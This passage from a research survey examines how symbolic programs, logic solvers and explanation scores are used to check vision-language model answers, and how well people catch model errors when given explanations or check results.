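Clark and Katz also check the translation itself. Their program uses a hand-built English grammar to work out the possible readings of a sentence, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the search is incomplete, the program abstains. When they restricted a reasoning program to certified translations, every answer it gave on three benchmarks was right, but it answered only 26%, 70% and 57% of the questions. The X-ray filter cannot abstain. It keeps or deletes every diagnosis, so a failure to understand the report looks the same as an unsupported claim.

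### Whether radiologists can supply the missing checks

Singh and colleagues address misperception by having the radiologist verify the findings the VLM reports, while the solver guarantees that the diagnoses follow from them. This division of work is sensible because the listed findings show the radiologist where to look, and a claim such as "the left angle is blunted" is easier to check than a whole paragraph. The solver also applies every rule each time, so it can catch a diagnosis that a tired radiologist forgot to write down.

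But the plan still leaves the radiologist to read the image, which is the harder part of the job. Someone who has just confirmed a blunted angle hardly needs a solver to think of an effusion, but even experts make mistakes when reading images. In the study by Lim and colleagues, three specialists reviewed the radiologists' original reports and recorded an unacceptable, clinically important miss in 13.9% of their ratings. A strike put the radiologists under unusual pressure for part of the study, so the figure may be higher than normal.

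Checking the listed findings also won't reveal findings the VLM left out. To find those, the radiologist has to examine the whole X-ray, as they would without a draft. A verdict of "supported" may even discourage them from doing so, if they take it to mean that the diagnosis was confirmed against the image.

The translation needs checking too, and Singh and colleagues propose showing the radiologist how uncertain it is, using a measure called grammar entropy. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), which introduced the approach, found that this measure identified faulty translations of logic problems well, but that the best warning signal differed from task to task. It may be less informative here, because a list of values in a fixed format leaves little room for the grammar to vary. A simpler option is to print each value beside the sentence it came from, so that the radiologist can see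 that "may be slight blunting" became "absent".

The filter also fits poorly with this division of labour. A radiologist who is supposed to judge the VLM's perception needs to see diagnoses that the findings don't support, because the VLM may have recognised the disease but failed to describe the sign. The filter deletes these diagnoses before the radiologist sees them. On CheXpert, 15% to 39% of the deleted diagnoses were right, depending on the model. If the filter instead marked them as unsupported and listed the missing finding, the radiologist could look for it and decide whether the diagnosis is right.

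## Programs and logic rules that compute the answer

The solver in the X-ray verifier can delete a diagnosis only after the VLM has written it. In another family of systems, the symbolic part produces the answer, so there is usually no earlier answer to check. A language model turns the question into a program or a list of logical facts, neural networks identify what is in the picture, and an interpreter or solver computes the result. These systems are attractive because their trace consists of the steps that actually produced the answer.

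### One question as a short program

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, an early system of this kind. GPT-3 receives a few example questions with handwritten programs, then writes a program for a new question without seeing the image. Each line calls one module, such as an object detector or a function that crops the image. To tell whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the image to one side of them and looks for a truck there. VisProg displays the input and output of every line.

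In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) had OpenAI's Codex write ordinary Python instead. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph can fairly have, one program finds eight muffins and two children, divides, and returns 4.

In this style, the question "Is the cup left of the laptop?" might become:

```python
cup = find("cup")[0]
laptop = find("laptop")[0]
answer = "yes" if cup.x < laptop.x else "no"
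```

Suppose the detector puts the centre of the cup at 0.31 of the picture's width and the centre of the laptop at 0.62. The program's last line compares the two numbers and returns "yes". If someone changes the cup's position to 0.80 and reruns the line, the answer becomes "no". By contrast, when Liu and colleagues swapped the zoomed-in regions, their models' accuracy changed little.

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". That is true of the comparison, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the detector recognised a cup or why Codex wrote this particular program. Readers who know Python can see two choices in the code. The `[0]` takes the first cup on the detector's list, so in a picture with two cups the answer may be about the wrong one. The program also takes "left" to mean the left side of the picture, not the laptop's own left.

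Some programs still rely on a neural model to produce the answer. Given a photograph of two cars, for example, ViperGPT answers a question about what the founder of one brand would say to the founder of the other. The program finds the cars and their brands, but its last line sends the question to a language model. The trace therefore shows which prompt produced the answer, but not how the model arrived at it.

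### Deriving an answer from rules

*Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning* (Eiter, Hadl and colleagues, 2025) uses answer-set programming instead of Python. The developer writes facts and rules, and a solver computes sets of conclusions that the facts and rules support.

GS-VQA uses GPT-4o to turn the question into a sequence of steps and list the relevant objects, attributes and relations. A detector, OWL-ViT, detects only those objects. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, assigns the attributes, and the system infers relations from the objects' positions or more CLIP scores. The resulting scene graph contains only the information needed to answer the question.

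For the question "What is the person in front of?", the extended abstract by Eiter and colleagues gives facts like these:

```
scene(0).   select(1, 0, person).
relate(2, 1, _, in_front_of, subject).   query(3, 2, class).   end(3).

has_attr(o1, class, person).
has_rel(in_front_of, o1, o0).    has_attr(o0, class, glove).
has_rel(in_front_of, o1, o12).   has_attr(o12, class, sky).
```

The first two lines encode the question: start with the whole scene, select the person, move to whatever the person is in front of, and read off its class. The rest describes the picture. A fixed set of rules defines what each step does, for example:

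```
state(TO,ID) :- select(TO,TI,CLASS), state(TI,ID), has_attr(ID,class,CLASS).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An object passes from step TI to step TO if the question selects a class at that point and the object belongs to that class.

The solver derives both "glove" and the expected answer, "sky", because the scene graph places the person in front of both. A tool called xclingo prints the derivation of each answer in English. The derivation of "glove" is essentially that o1 is a person, o1 is in front of o0, and o0 is a glove. Someone looking for the mistake can go straight to the fact that o1 is in front of o0, without which the solver could not derive "glove".

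Eiter and colleagues claim "full transparency into the reasoning process". This describes the steps from the facts to the answer well, but the derivation starts from those facts, so it doesn't explain why the vision models detected a glove or placed the person in front of it.

They also propose using the system to explain answers from more opaque models. They got the derivation of "sky" by adding a constraint that the answer must be "sky". The same constraint would produce the same derivation if a VLM had answered "sky", and the solver could also have produced a derivation for "glove" if the VLM had said that. Like a citation added afterwards, either derivation would support the VLM's answer without showing how the VLM reached it.

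The rules can also carry assumptions that are easy to overlook. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) includes the handwritten rules for the question "Is the frisbee yellow?" One rule derives "yes" if the selected frisbee is yellow. Another derives "no" whenever the solver can't derive "yes", which is the closed-world assumption again. If the detector misses a yellow frisbee, the solver therefore reaches the wrong answer, "no", through valid steps.

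### How one false detection spreads

A program passes each result to the next step, so an early mistake can make every later result wrong. If a program has four steps and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 66% of the time.

*VIRO* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies these cascading errors using phrases like "the cup left of the laptop". The system has to draw a box around the object or report that the picture doesn't contain it. If the detector draws a box for an object that isn't there, earlier systems accept the box, apply the rest of the phrase to it and return a result. Under ViperGPT's instructions, a program uses the whole picture in place of the object when the detector finds nothing. The cup program would then place the missing cup at 0.5, the centre of the picture, and answer "yes" because 0.5 is less than 0.62.

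VIRO puts a check inside the operations. Its FIND operation runs Grounding DINO, cuts out each box and uses CLIP to compare the label with $K$ common categories, one at a time:

$$S(l \mid I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(I,\,l)/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(I,\,l)/\tau} + e^{\,\text{sim}(I,\,c_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $I$ is the cut-out region, $l$ is the label ("cup"), $c_k$ is one of the other categories, "sim" is CLIP's measure of how well a text fits an image, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. FIND discards the box if the score is too low. The threshold varies by label because CLIP tends to give common things higher scores. Another operation, FIND_DIRECTION, tests whether one box lies to the left of another. If an operation has no candidates left, the program stops and reports that there is no such object. The trace then shows whether the picture has no cup or has one on the wrong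 side.

Park and colleagues tested the systems on phrases that describe people in photographs. Some of the phrases match nobody in the picture. The last column gives the time each system took to process a new phrase and one picture.

| System | Present targets located (%) | Absent targets rejected (%) | Average of the two | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO alone | 57.2 | 22.8 | 40.0 | 0.2 |
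| ViperGPT | 66.7 | 0.2 | 33.4 | 30.2 |
| NAVER | 64.2 | 3.4 | 33.8 | 7.7 |
| VIRO | 71.9 | 50.2 | 61.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.7 | 47.3 | 69.5 | 9.4 |

VIRO rejects far more absent targets than the older program systems, but it still draws a box for half of them. The location figures for ViperGPT and NAVER exclude the phrases on which they failed to run properly (3.5% and 6.0%, respectively). VIRO failed on less than 0.1% of phrases.

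Most of VIRO's improvement comes from running the program's operations, not from the added checks. The operations alone raised the rejection rate from 22.8% with just the detector to 38.9%, probably because the program has to find everything the phrase mentions. The geometric checks added 0.4 points. The CLIP check added another 10.9 but lowered the share of present targets located from 74.6% to 71.9%. Nearly all of the checks' gain therefore comes from a neural network whose judgment the trace records only as a score.

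Park and colleagues argue that NAVER checks too late. After it finishes reasoning, NAVER uses a VLM to check whether the chosen object meets the description. By then, a false detection may have passed through every step. But NAVER also responds to failures along the way. If it finds no object, it lowers the detector's threshold and tries again, and if the logic yields no candidate, it writes a new logical program. It makes up to five such attempts.

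When Park and colleagues had NAVER stop at the first sign of an absent target, it rejected 71.6% of absent targets and located 54.8% of present ones. The average, 63.2%, is higher than VIRO's. NAVER had evidently done poorly on absent targets mainly because it kept retrying until it found something. The detection stage accounted for two thirds of the rejections and the final check for only about a fifth. The paper doesn't include a fair test of timing, which would compare running the same CLIP check in VIRO at every FIND with running it once at the end.

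VIRO takes 12.2 seconds to write a program and 0.7 seconds to run it, so it needs less total time than Qwen when someone searches two or more pictures for the same thing. If GPT-4o writes the program, that step takes about a second.

### When an arbiter chooses between two answers

A hard decision at each step discards information. If a detector is 45% sure that an object is a cup, a program with a threshold of 50% loses the cup for good. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, keep the uncertainty. Their programs send a VLM simple questions about each object, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box brown?", and turn its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the score from 1. To decide whether a picture contains a brown dog, the program computes

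$$\max_i\; \min(\text{brown}_i,\ \text{dog}_i)$$

over all objects $i$. Suppose the first object scores 0.4 for "brown" and 0.9 for "dog", and the second scores 0.8 and 0.6. The minimums are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second object decides the result, with a score of 0.6.

The program doesn't always do better than the VLM it relies on. On Ref-Adv, a set of photographs with similar-looking distractors, InternVL2.5-8B located 76.1% of the described objects by itself, while NePTune's programs using the same VLM located 71.6%. Kamali and Kordjamshidi therefore give the system two ways to choose between the answers. A confidence gate keeps the program's answer if its best candidate stands out clearly enough from the others, and otherwise uses the VLM's. An arbiter shows both answers to a VLM, which picks the one that fits the description better.

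| VLM | Gate: accuracy (%) | Gate: program's answers used (%) | Arbiter: accuracy (%) | Arbiter: program's answers used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 76.7 | 71.1 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 80.9 | 73.6 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 60.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 | 29.7 |

InternVL2.5 scores two points higher with the arbiter than alone, but the program's trace no longer fully explains the answer. In 22% of cases, the system returns the VLM's own choice, and the trace describes how the program computed a rejected answer. In the other 78%, the trace shows how the program computed the answer but not why the arbiter chose it. With Ovis, the program supplies fewer than a third of the answers, so its trace usually doesn't explain the answer the system returns.

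The gate preserves more of the record. A person can see that the program's confidence was, say, 0.55 against a threshold of 0.60, and reproduce the decision to use the VLM's answer, though that answer still comes without a derivation. Compared with the arbiter, this explicit rule lowers accuracy by 1.4 points for InternVL2.5 and by almost nothing for Qwen2VL.

Either method can still produce an incorrect program. Given a phrase about an adult giraffe licking a baby one, one program treated "baby giraffe" as a relation between two objects and referred to a green box where it needed a red one. The mismatch made the program crash, so the error was obvious. About 99% of NePTune's programs for Ref-Adv run without crashing, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi report that most of the remaining program errors are logical ones, in which the language model combines the conditions wrongly. These programs still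 return an answer, so someone has to read the code to notice the error.

### Rules that a model proposes

A developer can also have a model write the general rules, then test them before use. *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026) does this for small Sudoku boards whose cells contain pictures of digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes. A VLM, Llama 4 Maverick, sees three labelled boards and proposes a rule in formal logic. The system converts the rule into a logic tensor network and trains it together with an image network. The logic tensor network scores how well a board satisfies the rule, from 0 to 1. If the scores don't separate valid boards from invalid ones well enough, the VLM receives the result and tries again.

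The system found a correct rule for digits, letters and Japanese characters, after 19, 13 and 9 attempts. The three versions differ in form but mean the same:

$$\forall x,y:\ \neg\text{same cell} \wedge (\text{same row} \vee \text{same column} \vee \text{same block}) \Rightarrow \neg\text{same value}$$

For clothes, 20 attempts produced only a rule that covered part of the constraint.

This discovery is modest. Afshari and colleagues supplied the five relations, including "same row" and "same value", so the VLM only had to combine them, and its training data surely included Sudoku. The system accepts a rule if it scores at least 0.95 on the test boards, where 1 means perfect separation. Choosing rules this way inflates their scores on those boards. The accepted rule for letters is listed at 0.90, below the threshold. Better evidence comes from ten other sets of boards, where the rule found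 for digits averaged 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the type of picture.

A reader can judge the rule without looking at any pictures. She can see that it forbids repeats in rows, columns and blocks, and spot a missing condition. While fitting the rule, the system also learned what the image network treats as the "same value", but she cannot inspect that in the same way.

Higuera Ruiz and colleagues tried rule-writing on a larger scale with GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about real photographs. Each language model started with an empty file and had an hour to write a complete set of rules, testing them on examples with a solver. The researchers then ran the rules on correct descriptions of new scenes and questions. The rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93% to 99% of the questions correctly. Those written by GPT-5 answered only 42% correctly,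 mostly because they often derived no answer. A handwritten set answered 77.5% correctly.

The handwritten rules scored 77.5%, which is lower than one might expect. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) write in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* that, given correct scene and question data, they can build programs for GQA that always infer the right answer. Their set has 60 rules and the one that scored 77.5% has 57, so these may be different sets, but being able to read the rules doesn't guarantee that someone will find the gaps. Reading the rules also gets harder as models take over writing them, since Opus wrote 343 for the same task.

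### What the programs cost in accuracy

Eiter and colleagues report that GS-VQA answers only 36.2% of 500 GQA questions correctly when it works from the photograph and the question as a user would give them. Hadl (2023), in *GS-VQA*, reports that an earlier version got 39.5% on a standard test set, compared with 49.0% for the best untrained system of the time. In the 500-question test, GPT-4o parsed 84.4% of the questions correctly, so the system gave right answers to at most 43% of the correctly parsed questions. Handwritten rules do much better on correct scene descriptions, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from the vision models.

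Results for NAVER also suggest that accuracy depends on the vision models. With GPT-4o mini writing the logic, NAVER located 91.7% of the people in RefCOCO, a standard dataset of photographs and descriptions of objects in them, when it used a detector trained on RefCOCO. It located 64.9% with a smaller detector that hadn't been trained on RefCOCO. The logical reasoning worked the same way in both cases, and a reader could follow it equally well.

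End-to-end models perform well on such tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B located 94.3% of the same people, against VIRO's 71.9%. Qwen had an advantage in this comparison because it is much larger than VIRO's vision models and, by Park and colleagues' classification, was trained for the task. VIRO's ability to reject absent targets is no longer a reason to prefer it, since Qwen does this almost as well when instructed to return an empty list if nothing matches. Without that instruction, Qwen's rejection rate apparently drops to about 3%.

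Programs help most where the VLM is weak. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, NePTune raised InternVL2.5's accuracy on counting questions from 74.6% to 87.1%. Qwen2VL already counted well, and NePTune lowered its counting accuracy from 87.5% to 70.2% and its overall score from 93.6% to 82.6%. Kamali and Kordjamshidi trace much of the overall loss to comparisons such as "same size", which Qwen2VL handles poorly when given marked objects one pair at a time, and the program carries those mistakes into its result.

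InternVL2.5 improved far more on images from a video game, where it located 7% of the described targets by itself and 70% with the program. Part of that gap may be due to InternVL2.5 having trouble writing box coordinates, since NePTune gets its boxes from Grounding DINO and uses the VLM only to score them. All of these VLMs date from 2024 or early 2025, and none of the papers compares its system with a leading VLM of 2026.

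## Whether people judge answers better when shown an explanation

A readable program or a correct citation makes an answer verifiable only if the reader notices when something is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether readers do. They differ in whether people could see the image and so check the answer themselves. They also differ in whether people saw only the model's explanation, which supports the answer, or also the result of a check, which can count against it.

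Over-reliance is accepting a system's wrong answer. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

### How many errors people catch by looking

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, measured how readily people notice hallucinations when they can see the picture but have no explanation or check. Forty volunteers saw pictures with short descriptions, some correct and some containing one wrong word. They had 15 seconds to find any wrong word, and five people judged each description.

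Pang and colleagues call a hallucination obvious if at least four of the five people noticed it. They call it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. Their dataset has 351 obvious hallucinations and 219 elusive ones. The obvious ones were mostly invented objects or mistakes about the whole scene, while the elusive ones concerned materials, small attributes and relations between nearby things. All five people noticed that a sky described as "cloudless" had clouds in it. Only one noticed that a boat described as wooden was not made of wood, and the median response took 2.3 seconds, so most people probably accepted the description without looking closely.

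The proportions don't show how common elusive errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to guess boldly at unclear details and left out hallucinations of middling difficulty. But a check's evidence may not be enough to judge a claim, even for someone who can see the picture. In the boat example, a detector's box would show the reader where the boat was, but not what it was made of.

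A developer might want to remove the elusive errors first, since people will catch many of the obvious ones. Pang and colleagues tried to suppress each kind separately by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with that kind and subtracting the pattern. At the strengths they chose, the version aimed at obvious errors worked better than the other version on elusive errors too in two of the three models. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, it lowered the average probability of a wrong verdict on elusive descriptions by 26.6 points, compared with 19.4 for the version aimed at elusive errors.

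### Reasoning that readers can compare with the picture

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each saw one picture of a social situation, a sentence describing it, a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

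The table shows the percentage of people who reported an error. The last two columns separate verdicts that matched the benchmark's label from those that contradicted it.

| Reasoning | All | Verdict matched label | Verdict contradicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

Although the workers could see the picture and were asked directly about errors, about a third didn't notice the contradictions or the made-up details, and six in ten didn't notice the missing steps. The true shares may be higher, because someone who answered "yes" may have had a different error in mind.

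Readers seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the verdict contradicted the label, reports of errors rose by 17 to 27 points, and they rose even for sound reasoning. Readers may have been right to report these errors, since reasoning that reaches the wrong verdict arguably contains one. The labels are also only a consensus on moral questions, so a reader may reasonably disagree with them.

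Missing steps are a problem for automatic checks too. Most of the checks described so far test claims the model has written down, so they have nothing to test when a step is missing. (The X-ray verifier is an exception, because its rules can reveal a missing diagnosis.) Park and colleagues gave the same task to six VLMs, which caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. With a prompt specifically about missing premises, detection rose to 90%, but half of the sound chains were also flagged. Missing steps were the most common fault in the six VLMs' own reasoning, where GPT-5.2 found them in roughly 56% to 68% of chains.

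People reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded more confident. They reported an error 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "might", 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely". These averages match the table only if they include reasoning chains that had no errors, so part of the drop may be due to people reporting fewer errors that weren't there. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

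People who missed a planted fault gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 it received when its reasoning was sound. Those who reported a planted fault gave it 1.99. Noticing the fault may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the model may have looked harder for faults.

Every worker saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better without it. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) compared answers with and without explanations in *The Illusion of Competence*, using systems that are now old. They secretly gave the systems greyscale versions of pictures that the participants saw in colour. They chose questions that each system had answered correctly from the colour picture but incorrectly from the greyscale one. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. All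 160 rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

People who saw explanations gave higher ratings for every ability, including colour, even though the researchers had expected the explanations to reveal that the system had trouble with colour. For the NLX-GPT system on ordinary photographs, the average colour rating rose from 1.73 to 2.36 out of 5, and the rating for overall competence rose from 1.64 to 1.96. These scores are still low, so people did not think the system worked well, but the explanations made a faulty system seem more competent.

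One example shows why the fault was hard to diagnose. NLX-GPT was asked what season a photograph showed and wrongly answered "fall", with the explanation "the trees are green and the grass is dry". Participants could see that the trees were green, but the system had received no colour information, so it must have guessed "green" from the presence of trees. Checking the explanation against the colour photograph, as CoRGI checks a reasoning step, would have confirmed that the trees were green without revealing the fault.

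### Explanations without the picture

Blind people use VLMs to describe things they can't see, which makes errors much harder to catch. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. The participants reported high trust in the application, although 22% of its answers to their follow-up questions contained hallucinations.

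*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) simulated this situation with online workers, who saw a question, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but never the image. The VLM had written the explanation after choosing its answer. The workers judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They didn't know that exactly half of the answers were wrong.

In a supplementary experiment, explanations made people much more willing to decide whether an answer was right, but not noticeably better at it. Seven groups judged answers to questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice set that requires common sense and outside knowledge, first without the explanation and then with it. The picture was hidden and half the answers were wrong, so it was sensible that, on average, 71% of responses were "unsure" when people had only the answer. After they read the explanation,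 24% were "unsure", and the accuracy of their definite judgments rose from about 59% to 60%. As a share of all responses, correct judgments rose from 17% to 46% and mistaken ones from 12% to 30%.

### Showing people the result of a check

He and colleagues then tested whether a score for the explanation would help. They define two. The first, visual fidelity, measures how much of what the explanation reports is really in the picture. GPT-4o turns each visual detail into a question that should have the answer "yes", then answers the questions from the image:

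$$\text{visual fidelity} = \frac{\text{questions answered "yes"}}{\text{all questions}}$$

This closely resembles Woodpecker's question-and-answer stages, applied to an explanation instead of a caption. A high score means the explanation is true of the picture, but the explanation may still not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation singles out the chosen answer. A program hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, and a language model estimates the probability $P(a_j)$ that the remaining text implies each answer $a_j$. For the model's chosen answer $a_0$, the score is

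$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(a_0)}{\sum_j P(a_j)}$$

In one example, a VLM answers that a photograph was taken at noon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building but not the time it shows, and cites the shadows as evidence that the sun is at its highest point. GPT-4o rejects half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implies the right answer, "afternoon", with a probability of 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57.

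In the main experiment, 30 people per condition judged ten answers each. The table gives the A-OKVQA results in per cent. Accuracy excludes "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 60.7 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| A random number | 59.9 | 50.7 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
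| Contrastiveness | 64.1 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Both scores | 66.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| The two scores multiplied | 70.2 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Visual fidelity in words | 68.6 | 45.3 | 11.3 | 9.7 |

Multiplying the scores worked best, raising accuracy by 11.1 points and reducing belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. But showing people a random number, presented as the AI's confidence in the explanation, also reduced belief in wrong answers by 10.0 points. It made them more doubtful of right answers as well as wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed.

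Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgment from general doubt. It measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones as

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If people become equally doubtful about both kinds of answer, $d'$ stays the same. Among definite judgments, the published rates give a $d'$ of 0.58 with the explanation alone, 0.56 with the random number and 1.31 with the multiplied score. The real score therefore did carry information that people could use, although the fall in over-reliance by itself would have been poor evidence of this.

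Explanations can also shift the judgments of VLMs, but in the opposite direction, toward accepting more answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 VLMs judged answers with the image in view. When a plain explanation was added, they rejected an average of 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. Average $d'$ did not clearly change. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with the explanation. Most of the others are likely to be too lenient as checkers if they read the answering model's explanation before looking at the image.

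The last row of the table is the most relevant to the value of a trace. Instead of a number, people saw up to two details that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it had not. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points over the numerical version and reduced belief in wrong answers by 13.4 points. Accuracy also rose from 64.7% to 69.1% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. A reader who knows which detail was not confirmed can work out whether the answer depends on it. Words did not help with contrastiveness, however. When people saw a list of other answers that the explanation might support, accuracy was 61.3%, lower than with the number.

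People paid less attention to what a number meant. When He and colleagues labelled the multiplied score as visual fidelity, accuracy was 67.5%, not much lower than with its usual label. Users may read any percentage beside an answer, including CoRGI's "importance" figures, as the chance that the answer is right.

Even with the best score, people believed 45% of the wrong answers. The benefit may also be smaller with current models. The answers came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model, checked its output, so some of the gain probably came from using a better model to process the image. On a larger set of A-OKVQA questions, LLaVA's explanations scored 0.18 higher on visual fidelity when the answer was right than when it was wrong. For GPT-4o's own explanations, the difference was 0.09.

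Readers, like an automatic corrector, have a break-even point. Suppose people kept the error rates they had with the multiplied score, and "unsure" counted as no mistake. They would then make more mistakes than someone who believed every answer once the model was right more than about 86% of the time. GPT-4o was above that point on the larger set, where it was right 91% of the time.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

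In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) collected nine descriptions of each picture, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen blind and low-vision participants, none of whom could see the pictures, heard a single description, all nine, or a combined version with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out unreliable claims.

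People flagged 0.53 claims per picture when shown one description, 2.24 when shown all nine and 2.62 when shown the combined version. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 4.76 with all nine and 3.93 with the combined version. Excluding matters of opinion, most of the flagged claims were wrong or speculative (18 of 23 in single descriptions, 69 of 86 in the sets of nine and 91 of 104 in the combined versions).

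The increase in flagged claims is harder to interpret, because nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The researchers also chose difficult and ambiguous pictures that models would be likely to disagree on. Agreement between models doesn't show that a claim matches the image, because VLMs often make the same mistakes, as Bugaud found. The summary would list a shared mistake under "agreements", where a blind user would have little reason to doubt it.

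### Boxes, graph paths, citations and solver verdicts

No published experiment seems to have measured both how many errors people catch and how long they take when they are given detector boxes, graph paths, citations or solver verdicts for a VLM's answers, though clinical journals may contain one. The claim that these records make answers easier to verify therefore rests mostly on how the records are designed. The same is true of the plan to have radiologists confirm the findings while a solver checks the diagnoses.

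The existing experiments also provide little evidence about how much effort it takes to judge an answer. He and colleagues made people wait before responding for as long as an average adult would need to read the explanation, plus ten seconds. This discouraged careless clicking, but it also means the results can't show whether a score saves time. Time matters because a check that raised accuracy slightly but doubled the reading time might be worthwhile for an X-ray but not for a holiday photograph.

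The closest evidence on sources comes from text. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged a model's answers in a fact-checking task, with two evidence passages available for every claim. They relied mainly on the evidence, and 64% opened both passages every time. Under these conditions, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and people often used the passages to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. However, study participants may be more diligent than ordinary users, and a short passage is easier to check than a long web page or a chest X-ray.

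A direct test for VLMs could show groups of people the same answers with no aid, with the model's explanation, with the check's record, or with a record from a different answer. The last group would serve the same purpose as He and colleagues' random number, showing how much of any improvement came from the mere presence of a check. Some answers should be wrong ones that the check passes, such as "This is Lalbagh Fort, in Dhaka" under a photograph of Ahsan Manzil. These would show whether three confirmed facts make people less likely to notice that the building is the wrong one.
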